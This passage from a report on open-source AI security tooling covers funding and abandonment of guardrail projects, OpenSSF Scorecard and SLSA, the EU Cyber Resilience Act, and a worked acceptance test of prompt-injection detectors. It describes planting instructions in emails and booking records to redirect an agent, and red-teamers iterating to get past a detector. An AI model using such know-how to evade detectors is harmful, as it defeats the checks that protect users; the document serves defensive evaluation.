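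The exception is a critical package with no active maintainer, for which Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort". That could have helped a project in LLM Guard's position, if Akrites regarded it as critical. But a substitute maintainer needs the package's release keys or its name to reach existing users, and the launch announcement doesn't explain how Akrites would get them from an owner who has left or refuses. The announcement also sets no target for the number of flaws fixed, and outsiders will find the work hard to judge because it is confidential.

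NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 inaugural partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the foundation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the list. The Alliance is now a Linux Foundation project, so the foundation holds the name, but NVIDIA has supplied most of the visible leadership. The only code in the announcement is NVIDIA's NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and trace.

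The Alliance's first joint proposal is a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses. In September it was still a request for comments, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. The week before the launch, NVIDIA had joined the Linux Foundation and several other companies in an open letter that asked policymakers not to restrict advanced open models. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in that position because it sells chips to run those models. Palo Alto Networks, an inaugural partner in the Alliance's effort to build open security tools, joined in the same month that LLM Guard's repository was archived.

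The Coalition for Secure AI is older, dating from July 2024, and belongs to OASIS Open, a technical standards body. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic. Sponsor representatives sit on a governing board, and a technical committee directs the working groups. The coalition has mostly produced guidance, for example on signing models and responding to incidents. This guidance can help an organisation set up its own defences, but it does not provide more maintainers for a scanner that has only one.

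### The $12.5 million

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced grants totalling $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services ($2.5 million), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers deal with the large number of AI-generated reports.

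The $12.5 million is a large sum by the standards of the field, as Alpha-Omega had previously made grants of a little over $20 million in total, but it is small compared with the problem. Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, wants to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split equally, the money would give 100,000 projects $125 each. It can do more if the programmes spend it on tools that many projects use or on a few important projects.

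Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, warned in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grants alone will not relieve the pressure AI tools are putting on security teams. He expects people who help maintainers sort and process the reports to make more of a difference, and thinks the Open Source Security Foundation can provide those people. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, said when Akrites launched that some maintainers are unreachable or haven't touched their project in years. A grant can't help a project if nobody is there to accept the money or the fix it pays for.

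Several of the donors also sell the AI models that find these flaws, so their donations help pay for work that their own products create. Stormy Peters of Amazon replies that the same models can solve the problem through better tools, if companies work with maintainers. However, Varun Badhwar, whose company Endor Labs belongs to Akrites, said in June that projects had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months.

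### What companies bring and what they can take away

The best argument for company involvement is that it pays for people's time. Inspect Evals could promise a first response to proposed changes within three days because somebody paid its engineers, and one volunteer reported that five of six submissions were reviewed in that time. NVIDIA pays garak's lead developer, and the scanner has had several new versions since 2024. Companies also pay for checks that volunteers rarely arrange. For example, Alpha-Omega, which companies fund, commissioned the audit of 25 AI projects.

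Abandonment is the best-documented drawback of company involvement. LLM Guard is archived, and the developers of Guardrails AI moved to other work as soon as Harvey bought their company. Volunteers leave too, as Sonar's survey showed, but a volunteer's departure usually removes only one person. A sale can move a whole team to a different product in a day, so a project with ten developers on one payroll may be more likely to be abandoned than its truck factor suggests.

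Evidence for the other two objections is thinner. Protect AI kept the expanded features of LLM Guard for paying customers, as it had announced it would. Companies would answer that the paid version funds the free one. That may be true while both exist, but LLM Guard's free version ended while the paid product continued. No one seems to have documented a case of capture, in which a company bends a tool towards its own interests, among these tools. Capture would also be the hardest problem to detect, because a scanner that omits an attack inconvenient to the company looks the same as one that includes it, whereas an archived repository carries a notice.

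## What do scorecards, badges and laws tell a user?

A program can detect signs such as an archived repository, and several schemes turn these signs into a score, a badge or a level. The results can reveal a good deal about how people run a project, but none of the schemes tests whether a detector catches attacks. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead makes companies answerable for the open-source components in products they sell, though it sets no minimum accuracy for a guardrail or scanner.

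### How Scorecard reaches a total

Scorecard is a free program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It examines a repository on GitHub or GitLab and gives it 0 to 10 points on each of 18 standard checks, such as whether the project has a security policy. OpenSSF weights the checks by risk, with 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The total is a weighted average:

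total = sum of (score × weight) ÷ sum of weights

If Scorecard finds no clear evidence for a check, it leaves that check out of the average.

The table shows an invented guardrail project. Its two maintainers work for the same company and merge their own changes without review.

| Risk level | Weight | Scores | Sum of scores | Sum × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | Safe workflows 10 | 10 | 100 |
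| High | 7.5 | Code review 0, branch protection 3, five others 10 each | 53 | 397.5 |
| Medium | 5 | Fuzzing 0, pinned dependencies 8, three others 10 each | 38 | 190 |
| Low | 2.5 | Contributors from several organisations 0, badge 5, two others 10 each | 25 | 62.5 |

The last column adds up to 750 and the weights of the 17 scored checks add up to 97.5. Dividing the first by the second gives an overall score of 7.7. If the maintainers began reviewing every change, the score would rise only to 8.5. A project with full marks on everything except code review would score 9.2.

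The missing check is for signed releases. Scorecard looks for signatures only on GitHub, but this project publishes only on PyPI. If the maintainers also posted unsigned releases on GitHub, the project would score 0 on that check and 7.1 overall, although its PyPI users would be no less safe.

A total of 7.7 is unusually high. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) collected scores for 146,951 npm packages. About 90% had totals of 3.6 or less, and the invented project would be in the top group, which ran from 7.3 to 9.1. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median of 2.9 for research software and 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects.

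Real projects show the same problem. slsa-github-generator, a tool that produces signed build records, scored 10 for code review but only 7 overall in OpenSSF's results of 21 April 2026. Another repository scored 5.4 overall the day before, and OpenSSF found no approvals on the 27 changes it examined. Someone who saw only the three totals would rank the invented project first.

OpenSSF warns against relying on total scores. The sample result in its documentation has a total of 7.9, but applying the stated weights to the 13 scored checks gives 5.4. The sample may be out of date. Whichever total is right, a user would want to know that the sample includes 1 out of 10 for maintenance and 0 for the security policy.

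The individual checks are more useful. Trivy's troubles began with a mistake in its pipeline settings, the kind of weakness that the checks on workflows and access tokens are meant to catch. An archived project gets the lowest score for maintenance, according to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), so that check would warn users against LLM Guard. But the same paper cites an earlier study in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 for maintenance. A low score matters more for a guardrail, which needs changes to handle new attacks, than for a small, finished tool that may not need any.

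Scorecard can detect whether someone approved a change, but not how carefully they read it. It also can't check whether maintainers use two-factor authentication, because GitHub and GitLab keep that private. A low score for review isn't always the maintainer's fault. OpenSSF acknowledges that projects with few active participants may be unable to require reviews.

No one seems to have published a comparison of Scorecard results for garak, PickleScan, LLM Guard and similar tools. OpenSSF runs Scorecard on a million widely used projects every week, and anyone can run it on others. The weekly scan omits three checks to save costs, so the total score on the website may differ from the one a user gets by running Scorecard themselves.

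### Badges, baselines and build levels

Maintainers earn OpenSSF's Best Practices Badge at the passing, silver or gold level by answering a public questionnaire about their own project. In its badge entry *package-manager-hardening*, OpenSSF calls this voluntary self-certification and warns that no set of practices can guarantee defect-free software. Maintainers can describe habits that leave no trace in the repository, but users then have to take their word for it. Scorecard only looks up which badge a project has, and it gave slsa-github-generator 5 out of 10 for a passing badge.

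The foundation's Open Source Project Security Baseline lists specific requirements in three levels. Level 1 is for any project, level 2 for those with at least two maintainers and some regular users, and level 3 for those with many users. A project has to meet every requirement of a level, so strengths in one area cannot make up for weaknesses in another. Level 3 requires someone other than the author to approve a change before it enters the main code. The invented project would fail level 3 despite its total of 7.7.

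SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, deals with how source code becomes the file that users install. It has three build levels:

- At level 1, the project supplies a record of how it built the package. Nobody has to sign the record, so it is easy to forge.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps.

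A 2022 description of SLSA lists four levels, so a claim of "SLSA 3" means little unless it gives the version. OpenSSF gave SLSA "Graduated" status, its label for mature projects, in early 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026).

Scorecard's own releases come with level 3 records. To check a download, a user gives a checking program the file, its record, and the expected repository and version. If the check succeeds, the file came from that repository and version. The code may still be malicious, as it was in LiteLLM's October release, which had a genuine signature.

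| Scheme | Who vouches for the project | What a user can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Nobody; a program reads public data | The result, by running the program again |
| Best Practices Badge | The maintainers | Answers that have public evidence |
| Security Baseline | The maintainers or an outside assessor | Requirements that have public evidence |
| SLSA, levels 2 and 3 | The build service | Which source and build process produced the file |

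*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) matches each Scorecard check to a threat in SLSA and concludes that Scorecard is adequate for assessing supply-chain security. The match shows that the checks address relevant threats, but not how often projects that pass them are attacked.

### Do higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities?

Two studies from North Carolina State University reached opposite conclusions about whether packages with higher scorecard scores have fewer vulnerabilities. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared the total scores of 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with the number of vulnerabilities reported in them. Each extra point was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. The relationship was weak, since the total score explained only 4% of the variation between packages.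 Models that used the separate checks explained at most 12%.

This doesn't mean that good practices cause flaws. Well-run projects look for flaws and publish them, so their counts, like PickleScan's, partly reflect how hard people have looked. Popularity could also raise both scores and vulnerability counts, because widely used packages attract more researchers and often have the resources for better practices. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads a year. Every one also had at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not test whether high-scoring packages are more likely to have none.

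Zahan and Williams tried to fix several of these problems in the larger study. They counted only vulnerabilities that were open at the time, including those in a project's dependencies, and adjusted for age, size and popularity. Higher total scores now went with fewer vulnerabilities. When they matched projects above the median score with similar projects below it, the higher-scoring projects had 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities. A revised version of the paper reports 5.2 fewer, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

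Part of the relationship is probably built into the score, because one of Scorecard's high-risk checks counts open vulnerabilities. A project with ten or more gets 0 for that check, which lowers its total. Zahan and Williams do not mention removing the check before comparing total scores with vulnerability counts. Their count includes dependencies, so it may measure how promptly a project updates other people's code more than how safe its own code is.

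Their other results are mixed. Projects with higher total scores updated their dependencies sooner in general, but in the matched comparison they took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable ones. Larger and newer projects with high scores were faster, while smaller and older ones were slower, perhaps because the extra procedures take time that a small team doesn't have. Code review was associated with more known vulnerabilities, and Zahan and Williams suggest this is because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden.

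Sonatype's *Open Source Security Practices* describes Scorecard's checks as highly predictive of whether a project has known vulnerabilities. The company's 2022 models covered 12,786 Java projects, according to Zahan and colleagues. But a check can predict reported flaws either because it makes code safer or because it leads people to find more flaws. Zahan and Williams criticise Sonatype's yes-or-no models for not showing the direction or size of the effect.

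Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Scorecard used to give 10 out of 10 for safe workflows to projects that had no workflows. It now treats such cases as inconclusive.

### Full marks for a detector that detects nothing

Scorecard checks whether a project runs automatic tests, but not whether those tests include any attacks. If the maintainers of a prompt-injection detector replaced its model with one line of code that labels every text harmless, and a second person approved the change, the project's Scorecard total would stay the same. The project could also keep its badge, and the build record for the new version would be genuine.

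Scorecard examines repositories on GitHub and GitLab, but the model is often hosted elsewhere. Meta and Protect AI, for example, publish their detectors' weights on Hugging Face. Scorecard could therefore give a high score to the code around a detector that misses most of the attacks in an outside test.

DepScope's rating of garak has the same gap as its rating of PickleScan. Version 0.14.1 gets 64 points out of 100, with full marks for maintenance and security, but none of the points depend on whether garak's detectors judge a model's replies correctly.

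### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in October 2024, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report certain flaws and incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The European Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026, replacing a March draft, and did not change either date. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can rule definitively on what the Act means, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

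The Act places most of the duties on the manufacturer, the company that puts a product on the market under its own name. The manufacturer must take due care that the product's components, including free ones written by volunteers, do not make it insecure. The Act's introductory text suggests several ways to do this, such as checking a component's history of security updates, searching for known vulnerabilities or running extra security tests. Scorecard can help with the first two but cannot replace testing the component.

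A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must tell the component's maintainer and fix the problem in its own product. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it must share the code with the maintainer. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in the product, and normally provide security updates for at least five years.

Nobody maintains LLM Guard any longer, so a company that included it in a desktop writing assistant launched in 2028 would have to find and fix its flaws alone or replace it. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) welcomes changes that make routine security fixes less likely to trigger heavy new paperwork. The coalition had lobbied for these changes, but they should also help companies that need to update a guardrail often.

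An open-source steward has lighter duties than a manufacturer. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer, so a lone volunteer cannot be one. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules, whereas a manufacturer can face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

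The Act mostly doesn't cover unpaid volunteers. *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* (Open Source For You, 2026) reports that the final guidance confirms freely available open-source software is generally exempt unless someone markets it as part of a commercial activity. People who only contribute code to someone else's project also have no duties under the Act.

A project can accept money without losing the exemption. Sorena AI's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Open-Source Software* (2026), which follows the March draft, explains that outside funding alone does not make a project commercial, but donations can if they work like a price, for example when only donors get updates. A donation button alone would therefore not end the exemption, but selling early access to new detection rules could.

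Free tools from companies are harder to classify. NVIDIA gives garak away, and paying its lead developer does not by itself make the tool commercial. A company that uses a free scanner to sell a paid version or support has a weaker case for exemption. Whether the scanner is exempt may depend on how closely it is connected to what the company sells.

### The reporting deadlines

Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller report within 72 hours of learning of it, and, for an exploited vulnerability, a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month after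 the fuller one.

These duties also cover products that were already on the market. The October attack on LiteLLM came almost six weeks after the duties began, so a manufacturer whose product included the malicious version may have had to report it. Manufacturers don't have to report every mistake a guardrail makes. If a detector misses an attack that does no damage, the manufacturer may have nothing to report, even if the detector's recall is poor.

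### Who is answerable when a volunteer's tool fails?

Under the Act, the company that sold the product is answerable to the authorities, even if the flaw is in an open-source component that a volunteer wrote. The company would have to show that it chose the component with due care and dealt properly with the flaw. A high Scorecard total might help it show that the component was maintained, but would not show that anyone had tested the detector.

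The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets individuals claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from a manufacturer whose product contains a defective open-source component, but not from a developer who supplied the component outside any commercial activity. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive does not cover a business customer's purely financial losses, so whether the customer can recover them usually depends on its contract with the seller.

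An organisation that downloads a volunteer's scanner for its own use has no seller to hold responsible. The common open-source licences provide the software without warranty, and the volunteer does not count as a manufacturer under the Act. If the tool fails, the organisation will probably bear the loss itself. The Act covers products, so some online services also fall outside it, and a company that runs a guardrail only behind its own website may have no manufacturer's duties.

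## How can an organisation test a tool before relying on it?

An organisation that will bear the loss if a free tool fails has good reason to run an acceptance test before relying on it. This is a test on the organisation's own data, with pass marks set beforehand. In the example used here, an invented company called Halden Freight has to choose between two prompt-injection detectors, A and B. Halden's AI agent reads 2,000 texts a day, half of them customers' emails and half booking records, and it can change a shipment's delivery address. The same steps work for other tools, though the items to label are the model's replies for a red-teaming scanner and files for a model-file scanner.

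### Writing the claim as a number

The claim "Detector A protects AI agents" is too vague to test, so Halden replaces it with two claims. The detector must flag at most 1% of the harmless texts the agent reads, and it must miss at most 10% of the texts that contain a planted instruction. The 1% limit allows 20 false alarms a day from 2,000 texts, which is the most the office can check. The 10% limit reflects how much damage Halden can tolerate, given its other controls. Both claims must hold at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so that a detector is unlikely to pass by luck on a small sample.

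The claims also depend on who the attacker is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing out secrets. Its results are weak evidence of whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own. Halden's attacker is someone who can write an email or fill in a booking form and wants to redirect a shipment. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists warning signs that a product only tries jailbreaks.

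### Harmless traffic and relevant attacks

Halden draws 2,000 texts at random from the past three months. It uses 500 to set each detector's threshold and keeps the other 1,500 for the test. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) splits real users' prompts in the same way. Testing a detector on the texts used to set its threshold makes it look better than it is. Liu acknowledges this problem with the thresholds in the study of fifteen detectors.

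The sample has to include booking records as well as emails. In Liu's study, Protect AI's second detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% and 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in two simulated environments. Detectors that raised many false alarms in one of these environments tended to do so in the other, so published false-positive rates on tool outputs can help a company draw up a shortlist, though detection rates were a much poorer guide.

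Halden's staff then write 300 malicious instructions and plant them at the start, middle or end of copied emails and records. Some are meant to redirect a shipment, some to change the agent's answer, and some to make it do an unrelated task. Liu found the unrelated tasks hardest to detect. PIGuard, which had been trained on similar inputs, caught 93% of them, but no other detector caught more than 39%. Using public collections of attacks saves work, provided the detector was not trained on them.

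Halden labels booking records by running each lookup with and without the planted text and marking the output as an attack if the two results differ. Liu used this method because software may reformat the planted text, so a search for the exact words can fail.

### How many attacks are enough?

If a detector misses a share p of attacks, the chance that it catches all of n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

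upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that nobody has yet seen. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the shortcut for samples of more than 30. If a tool misses none of 300 attacks, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.99%, so about 300 attacks are needed to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. No misses in 60 attacks supports only a claim that it is below 5%.

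A detector that misses some attacks needs an interval. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this interval shrinks to nothing when there are no misses, as if the detector were certainly perfect. In their simulations with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses for yes-or-no results. With m as the observed miss rate and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

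[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a detector misses five of 100 attacks, the Wilson interval for its miss rate is 2.2% to 11.2%. The detector would fail Halden's 10% limit because the top of the interval is above 10%, even though the observed miss rate is 5%. With 300 attacks, a detector can miss up to 19 and still pass. Halden should choose the statistical method in advance because different methods give different upper limits. For no misses in 300 attacks, the Wilson interval ends at 1.3%, while the one-sided bound is 0.99%.

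Estimating a detector's recall more precisely requires many more test attacks. According to a table in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), testing a detector with 90% recall takes 40 attacks for a margin of ten percentage points either way, 145 for five points and 562 for two and a half.

These numbers assume independent attacks. If Halden wrote 30 attacks and made ten variants of each, a detector that caught one variant would probably catch its siblings. Anglin uses a standard correction for such groups:

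effective number = n ÷ (1 + ρ(B − 1))

B is the number of variants per attack, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 300 texts count as only about 55 independent attacks, and finding no misses would support a miss rate below about 5.5% instead of 1%. Halden's staff therefore write each attack separately, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. Attacks by the same writer may still resemble one another, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty a little.

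### Labels, frozen settings and results

Two employees label 200 of the texts without seeing each other's labels or any detector's results. They disagree on six, or 3%, which is a problem when the pass mark for false alarms is 1%. All six are ordinary requests that resemble attacks, such as "Ignore my last email and deliver to the warehouse". The employees agree to count a text as an attack only if it asks the agent for something the sender has no right to request. After the run, they check every supposedly harmless text that a detector flagged. These are mixed with texts it let through, so the employees can't tell which were flagged.

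Before the run, Halden records the pass marks, the version of each package and model, the threshold, and how the software splits long texts. It sets each threshold so that the detector flags two of the 500 texts reserved for this purpose. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the models that ranked attacks best overall were not always the best at low false-positive rates, so it matters to compare detectors at such a rate.

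| | Detector A | Detector B | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged | 6 of 1,500 (0.4%) | 9 of 1,500 (0.6%) | |
| 95% interval | 0.2–0.9% | 0.3–1.1% | At most 1% |
| Attacks missed | 12 of 300 (4%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | |
| 95% interval | 2.3–6.9% | 0.3–2.9% | At most 10% |

A passes. B misses fewer attacks but narrowly fails on false alarms. Halden shouldn't relax the mark to 1.2%, because a company that changes its marks after seeing the results can justify any choice. It could test B again on 3,000 new harmless texts and record both runs. If B flagged 18 of them, again 0.6%, the upper end of the interval would be 0.95% and B would pass. Harmless texts are easy to collect, so Halden would have done better to start with 3,000. For now it continues with A, knowing that most alarms will still be false if real attacks are rare.

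### Attacks outside the sample

The interval for A's miss rate applies only to attacks from the pool Halden sampled, not to other kinds of attack. In Liu's study, a detector called Prismor caught 72.2% of 432 attacks in one simulated environment, which gives an interval of about 68% to 76% if the attacks were independent. In the other environment it caught 15.2%. Testing more attacks from the first environment would have narrowed the interval but would not have shown how much worse Prismor did in the second.

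Real attackers also adapt, so Halden gives two engineers two days to get instructions past A and lets them see its score after each attempt. They record what worked and how long the first success took. The percentage of attempts that succeed would mean little, because the engineers keep refining whatever gets through.

### Crashes, timeouts and long texts

A test that feeds a detector one tidy text at a time can miss failures in the software around it. Halden stops the detector while the agent is running and finds that the application treats a missing verdict as "harmless". Halden then changes the application to hold texts without a verdict for a person to review. When the detector times out in a repeat of the test, Halden counts an attack that gets through as a miss and a harmless text that the application holds as a false alarm.

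Long texts need a separate test. Many detectors process at most 512 tokens at a time, so they miss an instruction near the end of a longer email unless the software splits the email into pieces. Halden also tries empty messages, damaged attachments and a sudden rush of emails. If a guardrail uses a language model, Halden should run the same texts several times, because the verdicts may vary.

### Retesting at each release

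A detector's verdicts can change after an update even if its name and settings stay the same. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times and found that the threshold with the best F1 on their tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A threshold that suits one version may therefore be useless for the next.

When A's maker releases a new version, Halden runs the old and new versions on the same texts. Of the 300 attacks, the new version misses ten that the old one caught and catches two that the old one missed. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Total misses rise from 12 to 20, and the interval now ends at 10.1%, so the new version fails. Halden keeps the old version for now and reports the ten misses to the maker. It can't keep the old version indefinitely if later releases also fix security flaws.

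Halden adds new attacks at each retest and reports their results separately, because the old set gradually goes out of date. It also retests when its own system changes. Liu cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on one set of tool outputs from 20.0% to 6.7% just by removing the field names, so even a new format for booking records could change the results.

Testing tools change too. According to its *Calibration* guide, garak compares a model's results with those of a reference group of models, and frequent updates to this group make runs hard to compare. garak also warns that its single summary score changes between versions. Changes are harder to track in services that update without the user's involvement. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) studied how frequent retraining of one such service, Perspective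 API, undermined comparisons with older toxicity scores. An organisation that relies on an online guardrail may need to retest on a schedule, since it may not hear about every change.

### Checks on the project

OpenSSF's *Concise Guide for Evaluating Open Source Software* (2025) suggests checking for a release and significant activity in the past 12 months, more than one maintainer, and timely fixes for security flaws. It also recommends testing the tool in an isolated environment to see whether it tries to send out sensitive data.

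A twelve-month limit is too long for a guardrail, since LLM Guard would still have passed both time limits in April 2026, three months before its owners archived it. Halden asks for a release within the past six months and a public statement of who pays the developers.

Halden then reads A's last ten security advisories and counts the days from each report to the release that fixed it. For comparison, PickleScan's maintainer took 65 days to fix the three flaws that JFrog reported. Halden also counts the people who approved someone else's change in the past 90 days and finds one person. This count is easier than calculating a truck factor.

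A has only one active reviewer, so Halden needs to know what it would cost to take over the code. An engineer spends three days building A from source and fixing one open bug. From that trial, Halden expects upkeep to take half a day a week, or about €15,600 a year at €600 a day. That doesn't include retraining the model, and a company that takes over a detector's code may still lack the examples it would need to do so. Of the fifteen detectors Liu tested, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough published information about their training data for an audit.

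### How the stakes decide

Suppose 50 planted instructions reach Halden's agent each year, 15 of them would work without a detector, and each success costs €20,000. The expected loss without a detector is €300,000 a year. At the upper end of A's interval, 6.9% of attacks get through, which reduces the loss to about €21,000. This assumes that the attacks A misses are no more likely to work than the ones it catches.

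A second control is to phone the customer, on a number already on file, before changing any address. If this stops nine attacks in ten, the loss with both controls is about €2,000. The call matters even more if attackers learn to get half their attacks past A, because it would then cut the loss from €150,000 to €15,000. The call alone would cut the loss to €30,000, so Halden should introduce it whichever detector it chooses.

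| Test result | State of the project | Cost of a failure | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Active, several reviewers | Small and easy to reverse | Use it |
| Passes | Active, several reviewers | Large | Use it with a second control |
| Passes, and the alternatives are worse | Too few people | Large | Fund its upkeep and add a second control |
| Fails | Any | More than the organisation can accept | Reject it |

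Halden's case fits the third row. Contributing €5,000 a year towards the maintainer's time would cost less than a takeover and would also benefit other users. Money can also pay for new people. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, used seed funding from Alpha-Omega to contract a small team of developers, according to Fisher's *Apache Trusted Releases platform begins second Alpha*. If A's maintainer has no time and doesn't want a colleague, Halden will have to budget for a takeover or choose another detector.

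An organisation that rejects a detector may not need a replacement. OpenSSF first asks whether the user can do without the new software. Halden could remove the agent's ability to change addresses, which would stop this particular attack without a detector.

### How Apache tests its own tools

The Apache Software Foundation's tooling team publishes comparisons of security tools that list what each tool looks for, how it works and how mature it is. One entry, for example, notes that a tool had only two commits, or recorded changes. In January 2026 the team ran Scorecard on Apache Trusted Releases, its own platform for publishing software, and the platform scored 6.2 out of 10. Scorecard found gaps in branch protection and a lack of static analysis. The team's AI audit of the code found entirely different problems, including weak cryptography and missing limits on repeated requests, so neither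 check could have replaced the other.

That audit tool uses language models to check code against a public list of 345 security requirements. The Apache Software Foundation's design document, *ASVS Pipeline*, sets out how to test it. The tool should find more than 80% of known flaws, fewer than 20% of its findings should be false, and it should complete more than 98% of the checks it starts. The document calls the second target a false-positive rate, but it is equivalent to a precision above 80%.

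The test material includes deliberately insecure code, a clean application that should produce no critical findings, and awkward cases such as an empty repository and one with more than 10,000 files. After any change to the prompts, the model or the settings, the team would run the tests again and compare the results with those from the previous version. Under the plan, the tool would retry after a timeout, but an unknown error would stop the run and create a public report for the developers.

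These are targets, and the version comparison in the document is only an illustration. The sample test with insecure code lists three expected flaws, far too few to support a claim of 80% recall. A tool that found all three could still miss up to 63% of such flaws. The team has better material in an earlier audit covering 253 requirements, whose findings people have already checked by hand, and plans to use it as the baseline for later versions.

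In August 2026, Apache scanned 230 repositories in three days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Before the scans, 75 project committees worked on descriptions of what their software trusts and which risks are out of scope, and Apache's security team reviewed each description. Scans with a reviewed description cost about a fifth less than scans without one, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. The teams also ran their own audit tool on the same repositories to learn what each approach did well. They report few false positives but give no count. Anthropic donated the computing capacity. The evidence would be stronger if project volunteers counted how many findings were real.

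### What a small organisation can skip

A small test can show that a detector is bad, but not that it is good. A detector that misses half of all attacks has less than a one in 700 chance of missing three or fewer in a test of 20. Several of the detectors that outsiders tested missed far more than half of the instructions planted in documents. An afternoon's test with 20 such attacks would probably have been enough to reject them for screening documents.

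A company with five employees can start with 20 attacks and 300 harmless texts from its own traffic. If the detector flags none of the 300, its false-positive rate is probably below 1%. The company can skip F1, kappa and a custom benchmark, and have a second person check only the doubtful labels. It can also use Liu's published code to build tests, or use another organisation's results to shorten its list of candidates.

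An organisation shouldn't skip the harmless texts, the fixed version or the crash test, because no outsider can test these for its particular system. But an organisation whose AI only summarises public web pages, with no private data and no power to act, could reasonably skip the whole acceptance test, because the worst result is usually a bad summary.

### Publishing the results

Few user organisations seem to have published acceptance tests of guardrails. Mozilla.ai comes closest, although it also makes software for running other people's guardrails. Its 2025 post, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, came with data and code. The post praised PIGuard and named the benchmark it used. Because of this, Liu could later search PIGuard's training data and show that the praise was too strong.

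In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Mozilla.ai also tested whether guardrails behave consistently when people ask for humanitarian help in different languages. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes related work with 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers scored the results, and Mozilla.ai published them. A small aid group could hardly afford to collect such material, and a general benchmark in English would not replace it.

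The main objection to publishing the results is that attackers can read them too. Someone who learns that Halden uses A, and which 12 attacks A missed, knows what to try first. Makers may also train their tools on published attacks, which would inflate the tools' scores on the next test. Halden can't publish its harmless texts because they contain customers' details.

Halden can still publish most of what other users need: the detector's version, the threshold, the types of text and attack, the counts in the results table, and whether the detector had trained on any of the test data. It can send the missed attacks to the maker privately first, as Apache does with sensitive findings, and keep half of its attacks secret for future tests. A maker or a foundation could also publish the counts without naming Halden, though readers would then have to trust whoever published them.
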